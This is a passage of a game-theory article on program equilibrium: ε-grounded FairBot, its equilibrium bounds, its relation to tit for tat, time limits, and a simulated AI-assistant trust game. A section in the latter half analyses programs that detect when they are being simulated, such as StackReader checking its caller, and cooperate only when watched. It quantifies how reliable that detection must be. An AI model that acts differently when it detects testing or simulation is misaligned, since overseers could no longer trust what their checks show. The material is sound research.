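With ε = 0.1, a player who lowers $q$ by 10 percentage points lowers $r$ by 9. The player gains 0.10 by cooperating less but loses 0.27 because the opponent also cooperates less. As long as ε is small enough, no program earns more than 3 against ε-grounded FairBot, and a copy of ε-grounded FairBot earns exactly 3.

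The two programs' probabilities of cooperating match, but their actual moves may not. Against an opponent that chooses its move by flipping a fair coin, ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with probability 0.55, whatever the opponent's actual move. It cooperates while the opponent defects in 27.5% of matches, and the reverse happens in 22.5%. Unlike CliqueBot, ε-grounded FairBot can therefore be exploited. This hardly matters in the prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs, because a player's expected payoff depends only on the two players' probabilities of cooperating.

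### Results against particular programs

With ε = 0.1, the formula gives these results:

| Opponent | Opponent cooperates | ε-grounded FairBot cooperates | Opponent's payoff | ε-grounded FairBot's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact or rewritten copy | 100% | 100% | 3 | 3 |
| CooperateBot | 100% | 100% | 3 | 3 |
| Program that cooperates 95% of the time | 95% | 95.5% | 2.915 | 2.895 |
| CliqueBot | 0% | 10% | 1.3 | 0.9 |
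| DefectBot | 0% | 10% | 1.3 | 0.9 |

Unlike CliqueBot, ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with rewritten copies of itself, because the proof of mutual cooperation doesn't require the two texts to be identical. One program can have its branches in reverse order, contain extra comments or use a different value of ε. It can even be in another programming language, as long as each program has an interpreter for the other's language. If the two communities in the earlier example settle on different versions of ε-grounded FairBot instead of CliqueBot, players earn 3 whichever versions meet.

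These programs still need opponents that respond to behaviour. CliqueBot defects against ε-grounded FairBot, which copies the defection 90% of the time. Oesterheld's 2022 note lists CliqueBot as incompatible with all of the more robust programs it considers. If everyone already runs the same CliqueBot, a player who switches to ε-grounded FairBot lowers their payoff from 3 to 0.9.

Filan's puzzle about CliqueBot and ReversedCliqueBot, which differ in behaviour as well as in text, doesn't arise for ε-grounded FairBot. FairBot runs the opponent only on FairBot's own source, and both of those programs output D on that input. Its decision doesn't depend on how the opponent behaves towards any other program, so there is no need to say which programs count as impartial judges.

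The program is also more tolerant of slightly uncooperative opponents. Against the opponent that cooperates 95% of the time, it reduces its cooperation by 4.5 percentage points. This lowers the opponent's payoff by 0.135, which is more than the 0.05 it gains by defecting. Both players still earn about 2.9.

Against CooperateBot, the simulation returns C, so ε-grounded FairBot cooperates and earns 3. DefectBot would earn 4 against the same opponent. ε-grounded FairBot can't exploit CooperateBot because it uses only the simulation's output, which is the same for CooperateBot as for a copy of ε-grounded FairBot.

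DefectBot gains from the unconditional clause, but the gain doesn't build up over levels of simulation. When ε-grounded FairBot runs DefectBot, DefectBot outputs D without running anything, so the chain is at most two calls long and only the first draw can produce cooperation. FairBot's loss is therefore ε, or 0.1 in the table. An unconditional C deeper in a chain doesn't help a defector, because the defector's program doesn't copy it.

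The clause also gives a definite outcome when no pair of fixed actions would be consistent. For example, an opponent might simulate ε-grounded FairBot and do the opposite. Van der Hoek and colleagues' approach gave no coherent outcome for a player who copies and a player who reverses, and naive FairBot would run forever against such an opponent. With ε-grounded FairBot, the chain of simulations stops, and the opponent reverses the final C at every second level on the way back up. The opponent's probability of cooperating is $q = 1 - r$. Combining this with the formula for $r$ gives $q \approx 0.47$ and $r \approx 0.53$. The opponent earns about 2.1, so it would have earned more by cooperating.

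### NicerBot, a version without simulation

Before Oesterheld published the ε-grounded FairBot, Jessica Taylor described a closely related program called NicerBot in an online discussion. In 2013, someone had posted a version called MimicBot that ordinary computers could run. NicerBot has access to a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about whether the probability that a program will produce a given output is above a given threshold. The oracle can answer these questions even about programs that consult it. It avoids contradictions by answering at random in certain cases where the probability exactly equals the threshold.

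NicerBot cooperates unconditionally with probability ε. Otherwise it uses the oracle to get the probability that the opponent cooperates, and cooperates with the same probability. Two copies of NicerBot always cooperate with each other. NicerBot defects against DefectBot with probability $1 - \varepsilon$, as ε-grounded FairBot does.

The programs here would halt without the unconditional clause, because there is no chain of simulations, but the clause is still needed to select the outcome. Without it, two copies would each match the other's probability of cooperation, and any shared probability from 0 to 1 would be consistent. Filan similarly says in the interview that naive FairBot could work for players with reflective oracles, "depending on the reflective oracle". With a positive ε, the equations for $q$ and $r$ have only one solution, so every reflective oracle must give the answer that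 makes both copies cooperate.

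## How much unconditional cooperation the equilibrium can bear

Two copies of ε-grounded FairBot cooperate for any positive ε. But when ε is 0.9, the program cooperates unconditionally 90% of the time, so DefectBot earns 3.7 against it, while a copy earns 3. A player who expects to meet this program should therefore submit DefectBot. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium only if unconditional cooperation is rare enough that defecting against the program earns no more than cooperating with it.

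### The bound of two thirds

Suppose Player 2 submits ε-grounded FairBot, and Player 1 submits a program that cooperates against it with probability $q$. FairBot then cooperates with probability $r = \varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)q$. Putting this into Player 1's payoff, $3r + 1 - q$, gives

$$3\big[\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)q\big] + 1 - q \;=\; 1 + 3\varepsilon + (2 - 3\varepsilon)\,q.$$

This payoff is linear in $q$. It equals DefectBot's payoff, $1 + 3\varepsilon$, at $q = 0$ and 3 at $q = 1$. By moving from full defection to full cooperation, Player 1 loses the extra 1 from defecting but gains $3(1-\varepsilon)$ because FairBot cooperates more often. If $\varepsilon$ is below 2/3, the payoff rises with $q$, so only full cooperation is a best response. At 2/3 every program earns 3, and above 2/3 DefectBot does best.

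A copy of ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with probability 1, so it is a best response whenever ε ≤ 2/3, the bound Oesterheld gives in the 2022 note. This agrees with the earlier finding that a program must respond to outright defection by cutting its cooperation by at least a third, since ε-grounded FairBot cuts it from 1 to ε.

The bound applies to each program separately, because Player 1's incentive to deviate depends on the ε in Player 2's program, not their own. Programs with ε values of 0.01 and 0.6 form an equilibrium, but raising the 0.6 to 0.7 breaks it, because the player facing that program can earn 3.1 by switching to DefectBot.

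The incentive to cooperate is small near the bound. DefectBot earns $2 - 3\varepsilon$ less than a copy does, or 1.7 less at ε = 0.1 but only 0.2 less at ε = 0.6.

### Other payoffs

Oesterheld's note covers only the payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0. With other payoffs, a second condition can matter, because a program that defects occasionally may gain even when DefectBot loses.

Write $T$ (temptation) for the payoff from defecting against a cooperator, $R$ (reward) for mutual cooperation, $P$ (punishment) for mutual defection and $S$ (the sucker's payoff) for cooperating against a defector, with $T > R > P > S$. Let $d = 1 - q$ be the probability that Player 1's program defects. FairBot then defects with probability $(1-\varepsilon)d$. The two moves are independent, because FairBot's simulation uses fresh random numbers. Player 1's expected payoff is therefore

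$$(1-d)\big(1-(1-\varepsilon)d\big)R + (1-d)(1-\varepsilon)d\,S + d\big(1-(1-\varepsilon)d\big)T + (1-\varepsilon)d^2P.$$

Subtracting $R$, the payoff from full cooperation, leaves the gain from deviating:

$$d\,\Big[(T-R) - (1-\varepsilon)(R-S) - (1-\varepsilon)\,d\,(T+S-R-P)\Big].$$

The expression in square brackets is linear in $d$, so it is at most zero on the whole range if it is at most zero at both ends.

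At $d = 1$, the program always defects, and the expression is at most zero when

$$\varepsilon \;\le\; \frac{R-P}{T-P}.$$

As $d$ approaches 0, the program hardly ever defects, and the condition becomes

$$\varepsilon \;\le\; 1 - \frac{T-R}{R-S}.$$

Full cooperation is a best response exactly when ε meets both conditions. Here are the results for four sets of payoffs:

| $T, R, P, S$ | Bound from full defection | Bound from slight defection | Largest ε that works |
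|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 1, 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 4, 3, 2, 0 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 7, 3, 1, 0 | 1/3 | below 0 | none |

In the first row, $T + S = R + P$, so the last term of the gain is zero and the two bounds are equal. Slight defection gives the tighter bound when $T + S > R + P$, and full defection does when $T + S < R + P$.

The second row has the payoffs that the political scientist Robert Axelrod used in his well-known tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Take ε = 0.4, which is between the two bounds. DefectBot earns $0.4 \times 5 + 0.6 \times 1 = 2.6$, well below 3, so someone who tested only DefectBot would conclude that cooperation was safe. But consider a program that ignores its input and cooperates with probability 5/6. FairBot cooperates with it 90% of the time, and the match goes as follows:

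| Outcome | Probability | Deviator's payoff | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.750 | 3 | 2.250 |
| Only FairBot cooperates | 0.150 | 5 | 0.750 |
| Only the deviator cooperates | 0.083 | 0 | 0.000 |
| Both defect | 0.017 | 1 | 0.017 |

The deviator earns about 3.017, so mutual cooperation isn't an equilibrium. The gain is tiny, but FairBot's own payoff falls to about 2.68.

Occasional defections raise the deviator's payoff here because they hardly ever coincide with FairBot's. The deviator almost always gains $T - R = 2$ when it defects and loses $R - S = 3$ when FairBot does. FairBot defects only 0.6 times as often, so the deviator's expected loss is 1.8 for each gain of 2. As the deviator defects more often, the two programs' defections coincide more often, which leaves both with only 1, and the advantage disappears at a defection rate of 1/3.

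In the last row of the table of bounds, no ε sustains the cooperative equilibrium. The payoffs 7 and 0 add up to more than two payoffs of 3, so two players do better on average by taking turns exploiting each other than by always cooperating. A program that defects one time in six earns more than 3 against ε-grounded FairBot, however small ε is. Some authors exclude such payoffs by requiring $2R > T + S$ in the definition of the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

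A similar bound applies to a three-player game that Cooper and colleagues analyse with a more general simulating program. A player who defects gains 5, and the other two players' responses reduce that player's payoff by 6. The others detect a defection with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$, so defecting is unprofitable if ε is below 1/6. With the payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, the gain is 1 and the loss is 3, so by the same reasoning the bound on ε is 2/3. The closer the gain from defecting is to the loss from punishment, the less often the players can cooperate unconditionally without making defection profitable.

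### Tit for tat in a single game

These conditions are already known from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The abstract of the original paper describes ε-grounded FairBot as similar to tit for tat, because both "start" by cooperating and then copy what the opponent did in "the last round". In the interview, Oesterheld calls ε-grounded FairBot "instantaneous tit-for-tat".

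The rounds correspond to calls in the chain of simulations, but in reverse order. In the previous section's four-call example, the fourth call returned C without running anything. It corresponds to round 1, when tit for tat has nothing to copy yet. Call 3 copied call 4 and corresponds to round 2, and so on up to call 1, whose result was the player's actual move. Only the last round of this imaginary repeated game takes place, and the program computes the earlier rounds to choose its move.

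Each call has probability $\varepsilon$ of being the deepest, so the chain corresponds to a repeated game that ends with probability $\varepsilon$ after each round and lasts $1/\varepsilon$ rounds on average. The textbook chapter *Repeated Games* gives the example of firms that bid for a city's building contracts without knowing whether the city will announce another project.

The payoffs match too. Against a player who cooperates with probability $q$ in every round, tit for tat cooperates for certain in round 1 and with probability $q$ in every later round. With probability ε, the round that counts is round 1, so tit for tat cooperates in the round that counts with probability $\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)q$, which is the formula for ε-grounded FairBot.

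In an ordinary repeated game, players receive a payoff in every round. Round $t$ takes place with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$ and is the last round with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$. Counting only the last round's payoff therefore multiplies every player's expected payoff by $\varepsilon$ and leaves the incentives unchanged. Cooper and colleagues prove a general theorem with this factor for their programs.

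The conditions for tit for tat to be an equilibrium against itself come from two ways of deviating:

- A player who always defects gets $T$ in the first round and $P$ afterwards. This doesn't pay if $\varepsilon T + (1-\varepsilon)P \le R$, which rearranges to $\varepsilon \le (R-P)/(T-P)$.
- A player who defects once and then returns to cooperation gains $T - R$. With probability $1-\varepsilon$ there is another round, and in it tit for tat retaliates, so the player gets $S$ instead of $R$. This doesn't pay if $T - R \le (1-\varepsilon)(R-S)$, which rearranges to $\varepsilon \le 1 - (T-R)/(R-S)$.

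These two bounds are the same as in the program game. Axelrod's theorem says that they are sufficient as well as necessary, so if the two strategies that give the bounds cannot beat tit for tat, no other strategy can. Shimizu and Takahashi (2003), in *Note on Complete Proof of Axelrod's Theorem*, found that Axelrod's proof was incomplete and supplied a complete one.

The correspondence between the program game and the repeated game isn't perfect when ε is above the bound. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and ε = 0.4, a player in the repeated game can alternate between defecting and cooperating, so that tit for tat cooperates whenever the player defects. This earns the equivalent of 3.125. A deviator in the program game earns at most 3.017, because its actual move and FairBot's simulation of it use separate random numbers, so it can't time its defections this way. The maximum safe ε is still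 the same in both games, because if the deviator defects rarely enough, its defections will rarely coincide with FairBot's even without timing.

The analogy also explains why the counter in the previous section failed. If everybody knows the length of a repeated game, a player can safely defect in the last round because nobody can retaliate. The opponent can identify this round from CounterBot's full counter. If the length is random, there is always some chance of another round. Cooper and colleagues similarly explain that their programs are stable because a simulated program can't tell how many time steps come after it.

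A small ε is good for cooperation because the imaginary game then probably continues and a defector will probably face retaliation. The equilibrium conditions set only an upper limit on ε. Naive FairBot is the extreme case ε = 0, where the imaginary game never ends and so never reaches the round that counts.

### What different values of ε cost

A smaller ε also reduces DefectBot's gain. Against ε-grounded FairBot, DefectBot earns $1 + 3\varepsilon$ and FairBot earns $1 - \varepsilon$, a difference of $4\varepsilon$. No program can beat FairBot by more, because an opponent that cooperates with probability $q$ ends up $4\varepsilon(1-q)$ ahead.

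In the interview, Oesterheld mentions this kind of gap as a standard measure of how exploitable a strategy is, and says that ε-grounded programs are as exploitable as the strategies behind them. For example, a player who always defects against tit for tat gets 4 in the first round while tit for tat gets 0, and each gets 1 in every later round. The total difference is 4, or $4\varepsilon$ after multiplying by ε.

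The drawback of a small ε is running time. Each call leads on average to $1 - \varepsilon$ further calls, so when two copies meet, each player's program starts an average of

$$(1-\varepsilon) + (1-\varepsilon)^2 + (1-\varepsilon)^3 + \dots = \frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

simulations. Here are the costs for four values of ε:

| ε | DefectBot's payoff | FairBot's payoff against DefectBot | Average simulations per player in self-play | Chance of more than 1,000 nested calls |
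|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.003 | 0.999 | 999 | 0.37 |
| 0.01 | 1.03 | 0.99 | 99 | 0.00004 |
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 9 | less than $10^{-45}$ |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1 | less than $10^{-300}$ |

Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 raises FairBot's expected payoff against DefectBot by 0.09 and makes self-play about eleven times as long. Reducing it again to 0.001 raises the payoff by only another 0.009 and multiplies the length of self-play by another ten.

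Some matches also take much longer than average. With ε = 0.001, about one chain in twenty exceeds 3,000 calls. Each call stays open until the call below it returns, so a match can run out of memory as well as time. A limit of 1,000 nested calls is realistic, because Python by default aborts programs at about this depth.

### Time limits

The proof that two copies always cooperate assumes no time limit. Suppose a referee stops any program whose chain goes beyond 1,000 calls and records its move as D. With ε = 0.001, each copy then defects in 37% of matches. Their chains are separate, so both cooperate in only about 40% of matches, and exactly one defects in about 46%. Each player earns about 2.26 on average.

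This isn't an equilibrium either, although 0.001 is far below 2/3. A player could switch to CooperateBot and earn 3, because ε-grounded FairBot needs only one simulation to determine that CooperateBot cooperates. If a player instead raised the ε in their own program to 0.1, both chains of simulations would almost certainly end within the time limit, and both players would earn almost exactly 3. With a time limit, ε can therefore be too small to sustain the equilibrium as well as too large.

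Opponents may have their own time limits. BudgetBot defects if its simulation takes more than one second. It never cooperates unconditionally, so against ε-grounded FairBot only every second call has a chance of ending the chain. If each call takes a millisecond, about 500 of the calls made in one second are to FairBot, and BudgetBot runs out of time with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^{500}$. This is about 61% at ε = 0.001, less than 1% at ε = 0.01 and practically zero at ε = 0.1.

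FairBot usually defects in these matches too. Unless it draws a number below ε at the start, it runs BudgetBot, which hits the one-second limit about as often as in its own chain. When that happens, BudgetBot returns D and FairBot copies it. In effect, BudgetBot's timer is an unconditional defection, and the outcome depends on whether it or FairBot's unconditional cooperation comes first. When ε is very small, the timer is more likely to come first.

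If BudgetBot instead returned C when its simulation reached the time limit, an opponent could waste two seconds and then defect. BudgetBot would already have stopped the simulation and returned C, so the opponent would earn 4 as long as the referee allowed more time than BudgetBot did. BudgetBot's programmer therefore has a good reason to make the time limit return D.

As *A failed solution to open-source game theory* points out, any program that must reach a conclusion about its opponent with limited resources may fail to reach one, whether or not it uses simulation. A commenter on the post suggests giving every match a budget of computing steps, or "gas", from which a program can pass a share to each simulation it starts. This would make the limit independent of the computer's speed. But if a simulated program can see how much gas it has left, the amount may reveal that it is in a simulation,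 much as the counter did.

Time limits also exist in practice. Filan took part in a tournament on the prediction-market site Manifold that disqualified any program for running too long.

### Drawing the depth instead of running the chain

In the interview, Filan calls the long chain of simulations "a little bit wasteful". Two programs that search for proofs of cooperation need a fixed amount of time for the proof, but two ε-grounded FairBots, which only simulate each other repeatedly, take longer the smaller ε is.

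Oesterheld largely agrees, but replies that a program doesn't have to run the chain naively. Before running the opponent, it could analyse both programs, much as a compiler analyses code to make it faster. If it recognised the opponent as another ε-grounded FairBot, it would know that nothing happens until one of the calls stops, so it could draw the depth of the chain directly from the right probability distribution.

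A single random number is enough. If $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1, then

$$N = \left\lceil \frac{\ln u}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)} \right\rceil$$

has the same distribution as the number of calls when both programs use the same ε. (The half-brackets mean rounding up.) With ε = 0.001 and $u = 0.5$, for example, $N$ is 693. The program would take the unconditional action of whichever player's program made call 693 and pass it through the 692 responses above it. For two FairBots, that action is C and every response is to copy, so the result is C whatever $N$ is. Oesterheld notes that a good enough compiler could see this and return C without any recursive calls, in which case it wouldn't even need to draw $N$.

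Filan suggests a cruder shortcut, in which the program compares the opponent's text with some known versions of itself, cooperates if one matches and simulates the opponent otherwise. Filan admits this probably wouldn't achieve much, because the opponent's text may fail to match over an extra space. But a failed comparison is much less serious here than for CliqueBot, because the program only takes longer to reach the same answer.

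A wrong match would be more serious, because a program that mistook a defector for an ε-grounded FairBot would cooperate and earn 0. The shortcut is safe only if the program can establish what the opponent's code does, and Filan remarks that this amounts to checking for some proofs. Oesterheld has in mind checking for a few specific patterns, as ordinary compilers do, rather than a general search for proofs.

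The shortcut therefore helps most when the opponent's program is simple and familiar. It does little against programs that are hard to interpret, such as large neural networks. Simulation is especially useful against those opponents because it works without understanding the code. But each run may be slow, so ε has to be large enough to keep the number of runs manageable.

Running time is a bigger problem for Cooper and colleagues' program, which simulates every player at every earlier time step instead of only the opponent at the previous one. The number of simulations at least doubles with each step, while the probability of reaching that step falls only by a factor of $1 - \varepsilon$. For ε below 1/2, the average running time is infinite, although the program halts with probability 1. But most of the simulations are duplicates. If the program stores and reuses each result, the average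 becomes finite and grows no faster than a fixed power of $1/\varepsilon$, provided the rule for choosing an action is itself fast to compute.

### Choosing ε

A player who can't use these shortcuts has to weigh the loss to defectors against the risk of running out of time. Suppose again that the referee records D for any chain of more than $n$ calls. Suppose also that a fraction $m$ of the opponents are DefectBots and the rest are copies that use the same ε. The player's average payoff is then

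$$(1-m)\big[3 - 2(1-\varepsilon)^n\big] + m(1-\varepsilon).$$

The values of ε that maximise this are:

| Limit on calls ($n$) | 1% DefectBots | 10% DefectBots | 50% DefectBots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 0.095 | 0.073 | 0.052 |
| 1,000 | 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

The best ε depends much more on the time limit than on the number of defectors. With a limit of 1,000 calls, increasing the share of DefectBots from 1% to 50% lowers the best ε by only about a third, while reducing the limit to 100 calls raises it roughly sevenfold. The chance of running out of time falls so steeply as ε grows that the best ε is always a little above the point where this chance becomes negligible.

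Choosing an ε that is too large also lowers the average payoff much less than choosing one that is too small. With 10% DefectBots and a limit of 1,000 calls, the average payoff is about 2.80 at the best ε. It is still 2.79 at ε = 0.1 and 2.75 at ε = 0.5, but drops to 2.14 at ε = 0.001. A programmer who doesn't know how fast the opponent's code will run should therefore lean towards a larger value.

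The largest safe probability of unconditional cooperation, ε, depends on the payoffs. If a programmer believes that the payoffs are 4, 3, 1 and 0, ε = 0.6 looks acceptable because the limit is 2/3. But if the temptation payoff is actually 4.5, the limit falls to 1/2, and the opponent gains by defecting. A large ε can also stop PrudentBot from cooperating, because PrudentBot requires its opponent to defect against DefectBot. Setting ε to 0.1 leaves a wide margin in both cases and needs only about nine simulations.

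The calculation assumes that all the cooperative players use the same ε, but players who choose independently may not. Each player loses to DefectBots in proportion to their own ε, while a chain ends sooner if *either* program has a large ε. If one player uses 0.1 and the other uses 0.001, the second player's program needs only about 19 simulations on average, compared with 999 if both use 0.001. The second player gets most of the saving in time and loses only a hundredth as much to DefectBots as the first. This backfires if both players try it, as does leaving out the clause altogether.

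## Programs that can tell a simulation from the real game

The calculations so far assume that an opponent's program behaves the same way when ε-grounded FairBot runs it as when the referee does. In the formal model this is true by definition. A program's output depends only on the opponent's source code and on random numbers, and neither differs systematically between a simulation and the actual game. On a real computer, a program can often find out more than that:

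- A clock may show that the match started a while ago, or that the program is running more slowly than usual, as it would inside an interpreter.
- Many programming languages let a function look up which function called it. In the actual game the caller is the referee, and in a simulation it is FairBot.
- The input may differ, as it did with the depth counter and could with a readable budget of computing steps.

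A program that looks up its caller can exploit FairBot completely:

```
def StackReader(opponent_source):
    if caller() == "referee":
        return D
    return C
```

FairBot's simulation of StackReader returns C, so FairBot cooperates. In the actual game, StackReader defects and earns 4, leaving FairBot with 0, whatever the value of ε.

FairBot's programmer could respond by running opponents in a sandbox with an empty call stack and a false clock. The opponent's programmer could then look for another difference between the sandbox and the real game. The referee can solve the problem more easily by running the real game in the same sandbox.

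### How reliable the detection has to be

Detection doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose a program always defects in the actual game. In a simulation, it recognises the simulation with probability $d$ and cooperates only then. FairBot cooperates with probability $\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)d$, so the program earns

$$1 + 3\varepsilon + 3(1-\varepsilon)d.$$

This is more than 3 when $d$ exceeds $(2-3\varepsilon)/(3-3\varepsilon)$, which is about 0.66 at ε = 0.01.

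A cleverer program would cooperate by default and defect only when it sees some sign that the game is real. Let $g$ be the probability that the sign appears in the actual game, and $e$ the probability that it appears misleadingly in a simulation. The program's payoff is then

$$3 + g - 3(1-\varepsilon)e.$$

A program gains by defecting on this sign whenever $g > 3(1-\varepsilon)e$. At ε = 0.01, the sign has to be about three times as likely in the actual game as in a simulation, but it can be rare in both. Suppose a program finishes unusually fast in 8% of actual games and 2% of simulations. If it defects only when it runs that fast, it scores about 3.02 and FairBot scores about 2.78. A sign that never appears in simulations breaks the equilibrium, however rarely it appears in the actual game.

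| ε | Detection rate above which defecting by default pays | How many times likelier the sign must be in the actual game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.66 | 2.97 |
| 0.1 | 0.63 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.17 | 1.2 |

These are calculations from the payoff formula, not measurements of actual programs. Both thresholds fall as ε rises, because a large ε already leaves little incentive to cooperate.

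### A coin that the opponent can read

An opponent that can read the random number FairBot draws may be able to profit without recognising simulations at all.

Suppose FairBot also shows the same number to the simulated opponent. The opponent can then defect if the number is below ε and cooperate otherwise. When the number is below ε, FairBot cooperates without running a simulation, so it never sees the defection, and the opponent earns 4. When the number is higher, the opponent cooperates both in the simulation and in the actual game, and both players earn 3. On average the opponent earns

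$$4\varepsilon + 3(1-\varepsilon) = 3 + \varepsilon,$$

and FairBot earns $3 - 3\varepsilon$. Reducing ε makes the loss smaller, but the opponent's program earns more than 3 for every positive ε, so mutual cooperation is no longer an equilibrium.

Showing the simulated opponent a fresh number solves this. The opponent still defects in the actual game when FairBot's real number is below ε, but it also defects in a fraction ε of the simulations, and FairBot copies those defections. The opponent's payoff becomes

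$$4\varepsilon + 3(1-\varepsilon)^2 = 3 - 2\varepsilon + 3\varepsilon^2,$$

which is below 3 as long as ε is below 2/3. In the imaginary repeated game, this opponent defects against tit for tat in the first round and cooperates from then on, so it gains if the first round counts and loses if the second one does.

In the appendix to the 2022 note, Oesterheld avoids the problem by having FairBot keep its random bits private when it runs the opponent. Cooper and colleagues can't do this in their version where every program can read a shared random sequence. Their programs instead remove one or more numbers from the front of the sequence before passing it to a simulation. If the actual game uses 0.62, 0.35, 0.04 and so on, a simulation might start at 0.35. The shortened sequence looks as random as the original, so the simulated program can't tell that anything is missing.

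The result of the coin flip can also leak by accident. Computers usually generate "random" numbers with a fixed formula from a starting value called a seed. If FairBot's source code contains the seed, an opponent can calculate FairBot's number in both the simulation and the actual game.

An opponent can also use random numbers to make repeated simulations uninformative. In the version without a shared sequence, Cooper and colleagues' program simulates the others at several earlier time steps, but these simulations all use later parts of the program's own random sequence. An opponent can base its decision on a number so far along the sequence that every simulation still includes it. The simulations then all give the same result, so fifty are no more informative than one, and a defection that happens with probability $q$ appears in them with probability at most $q$. This matters in some games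 with more players, but not in the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used here, where FairBot needs only one simulation.

### Programs that deliberately never halt

An opponent that can't deceive FairBot might still stall it by running forever. FairBot has to wait for the program it simulates, so it would run forever too, except in the fraction ε of matches where it doesn't simulate. Whether this benefits the opponent depends on how the referee scores programs that never stop.

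The jamming program receives the same input in the actual game as in the simulation, so it hangs there too. If the referee records a program that hangs as playing D, the jamming program earns $1 + 3\varepsilon$, the same as DefectBot.

Under other scoring rules, making FairBot hang can be worth as much as making it cooperate, but a program still does better by returning C than by hanging. Suppose a player whose program hangs gets 0, while the other player gets the best payoff that their own action allows. A program that hangs in the simulation with some probability also hangs in the actual game with that probability, and gets 0 when it does. Returning C instead would have the same effect on FairBot without that loss. A referee can also remove the incentive to make FairBot hang by scoring the player whose program hangs as if it had cooperated and the other player as if they had faced a defector.

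Leaving the payoffs undefined, as Cooper and colleagues do, creates a different problem. They look for a best response only among programs that halt, which could make the following threat effective:

```
def ExtortBot(opponent_source):
    if run(opponent_source, my_source) == C:
        return D
    while True:
        pass
```

ExtortBot runs forever if its opponent defects, so any program that halts against it must cooperate, and earns 0. CooperateBot counts as a best response to ExtortBot because no permitted program does better. ExtortBot is also a best response to CooperateBot, against which it earns 4. The pair would be an equilibrium in which one player gets 0, although DefectBot earns at least 1 in any match that finishes.

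Cooper and colleagues exclude such threats from their general results on simulation-based programs by requiring programs to halt "output independently". This means the programs must still halt with probability 1 if one of them is replaced with any other program that halts on the same inputs. ExtortBot and CooperateBot fail this test because ExtortBot runs forever if DefectBot replaces CooperateBot. Cooper and colleagues' own ε-grounded programs pass it.

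Tennenholtz's remedy, a language in which every program halts, would also exclude ε-grounded FairBot. In self-play, ε-grounded FairBot halts with probability 1, but it would run forever if every random number drawn were above ε.

A budget of computing steps guarantees that matches end. But if a program passes only part of its budget to a simulation, the opponent can tell the simulation from the real game without reading the budget, by starting a computation that only the full budget covers. FairBot would have to treat a simulation that runs out of steps as a defection, for the same reason that BudgetBot does.

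### Testing the opponent against a stand-in

*A failed solution to open-source game theory* tries to avoid long chains of simulations. Its first proposal, the test against CooperateBot, fails because an opponent can recognise CooperateBot. The post makes this argument about stand-ins that ignore their opponents, but it applies to any stand-in whose text differs from the testing program's. The opponent's program assigns an action to every text it might receive, so it can give C for the stand-in's text and D for the tester's.

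ε-grounded FairBot avoids this by testing the opponent on FairBot's own text, which is also the opponent's input in the actual game. The drawback is that an opponent that also simulates will run FairBot again, which starts the chain. CooperateBot ends the chain after one step because it doesn't run anything, but then the test no longer shows how the opponent treats FairBot.

The post's second proposal is the inspector that edits the opponent's code and cooperates if the result can no longer defect. If the edit replaced *every* simulation with the answer C, the following program could exploit the inspector:

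```
def DoubleStandard(opponent_source):
    if run(opponent_source, DefectBot_source) == C:
        return C
    return D
```

DoubleStandard cooperates only with programs that cooperate with DefectBot. After the edit, its condition reads "if C equals C", so the edited program always cooperates and passes the test. But the real inspector defects against DefectBot, so in the actual game DoubleStandard defects and earns 4.

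The post therefore narrows the edit to simulations in which the opponent's program runs the inspector on the opponent's own source. DoubleStandard contains no such simulation, so it fails the test. The inspector also substitutes its own source wherever the opponent's code checks whom it is facing, which removes any branches meant for other programs. This makes the inspection harder to fool than the test with CooperateBot, because it examines how the program treats the inspector, its actual opponent.

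Two inspectors still defect against each other, because neither runs the other and the edit has nothing to replace. Treating an inspection like a simulation, and assuming that it gives a favourable result, would make inspectors exploitable. The rule would have to cover inspections of edited copies, because an inspector examines an edited copy of its opponent. A variant of DoubleStandard could then rewrite its opponent's code as "return D", inspect that, and cooperate only if the result is C. The inspector would assume that the result is C and approve the program, which would then defect.

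In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld mentions a "pure simulation" game, in which programs can run each other but can't read each other's code. Disguised calls, which a program can create by copying or renaming the opponent's code, would be less of a problem there because it is much clearer what it means to replace every call to a program with a fixed action. But such a game also rules out every method that depends on reading the opponent's code, including proofs.

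### Paying to simulate the other player

Most work on program equilibrium assumes that reading the opponent's code doesn't reduce a player's payoff. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which only one player can simulate the other and must give up some payoff to do so.

In their main example, Alice is considering letting an AI assistant from a company called Bobble manage her savings of 100,000 dollars. If Bobble instructs the AI to cooperate, Alice and Bobble each gain 25,000. If Bobble instructs it to defect, Bobble takes 150,000 and Alice loses her savings. Without simulation, Bobble would defect with high probability in every equilibrium, so Alice declines the assistant and both gain nothing.

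Now suppose that Alice can pay 7,000 to simulate the AI and find out what it will do. A new equilibrium appears, in which both sides randomise:

- Bobble defects with probability 7/100. Trusting Bobble without checking then costs Alice an average of 7,000 compared with knowing its action, which is exactly the price of a simulation. She is indifferent between the two.
- Alice simulates with probability 5/6 and trusts blindly with probability 1/6. Bobble gets 25,000 by cooperating, and an average of 150,000/6 = 25,000 by defecting, so it is indifferent too.

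Alice gains 16,250 on average and Bobble gains 25,000. If the simulation becomes cheaper, Alice still uses it five times out of six, but Bobble defects less often because its probability of defecting has to match the new price.

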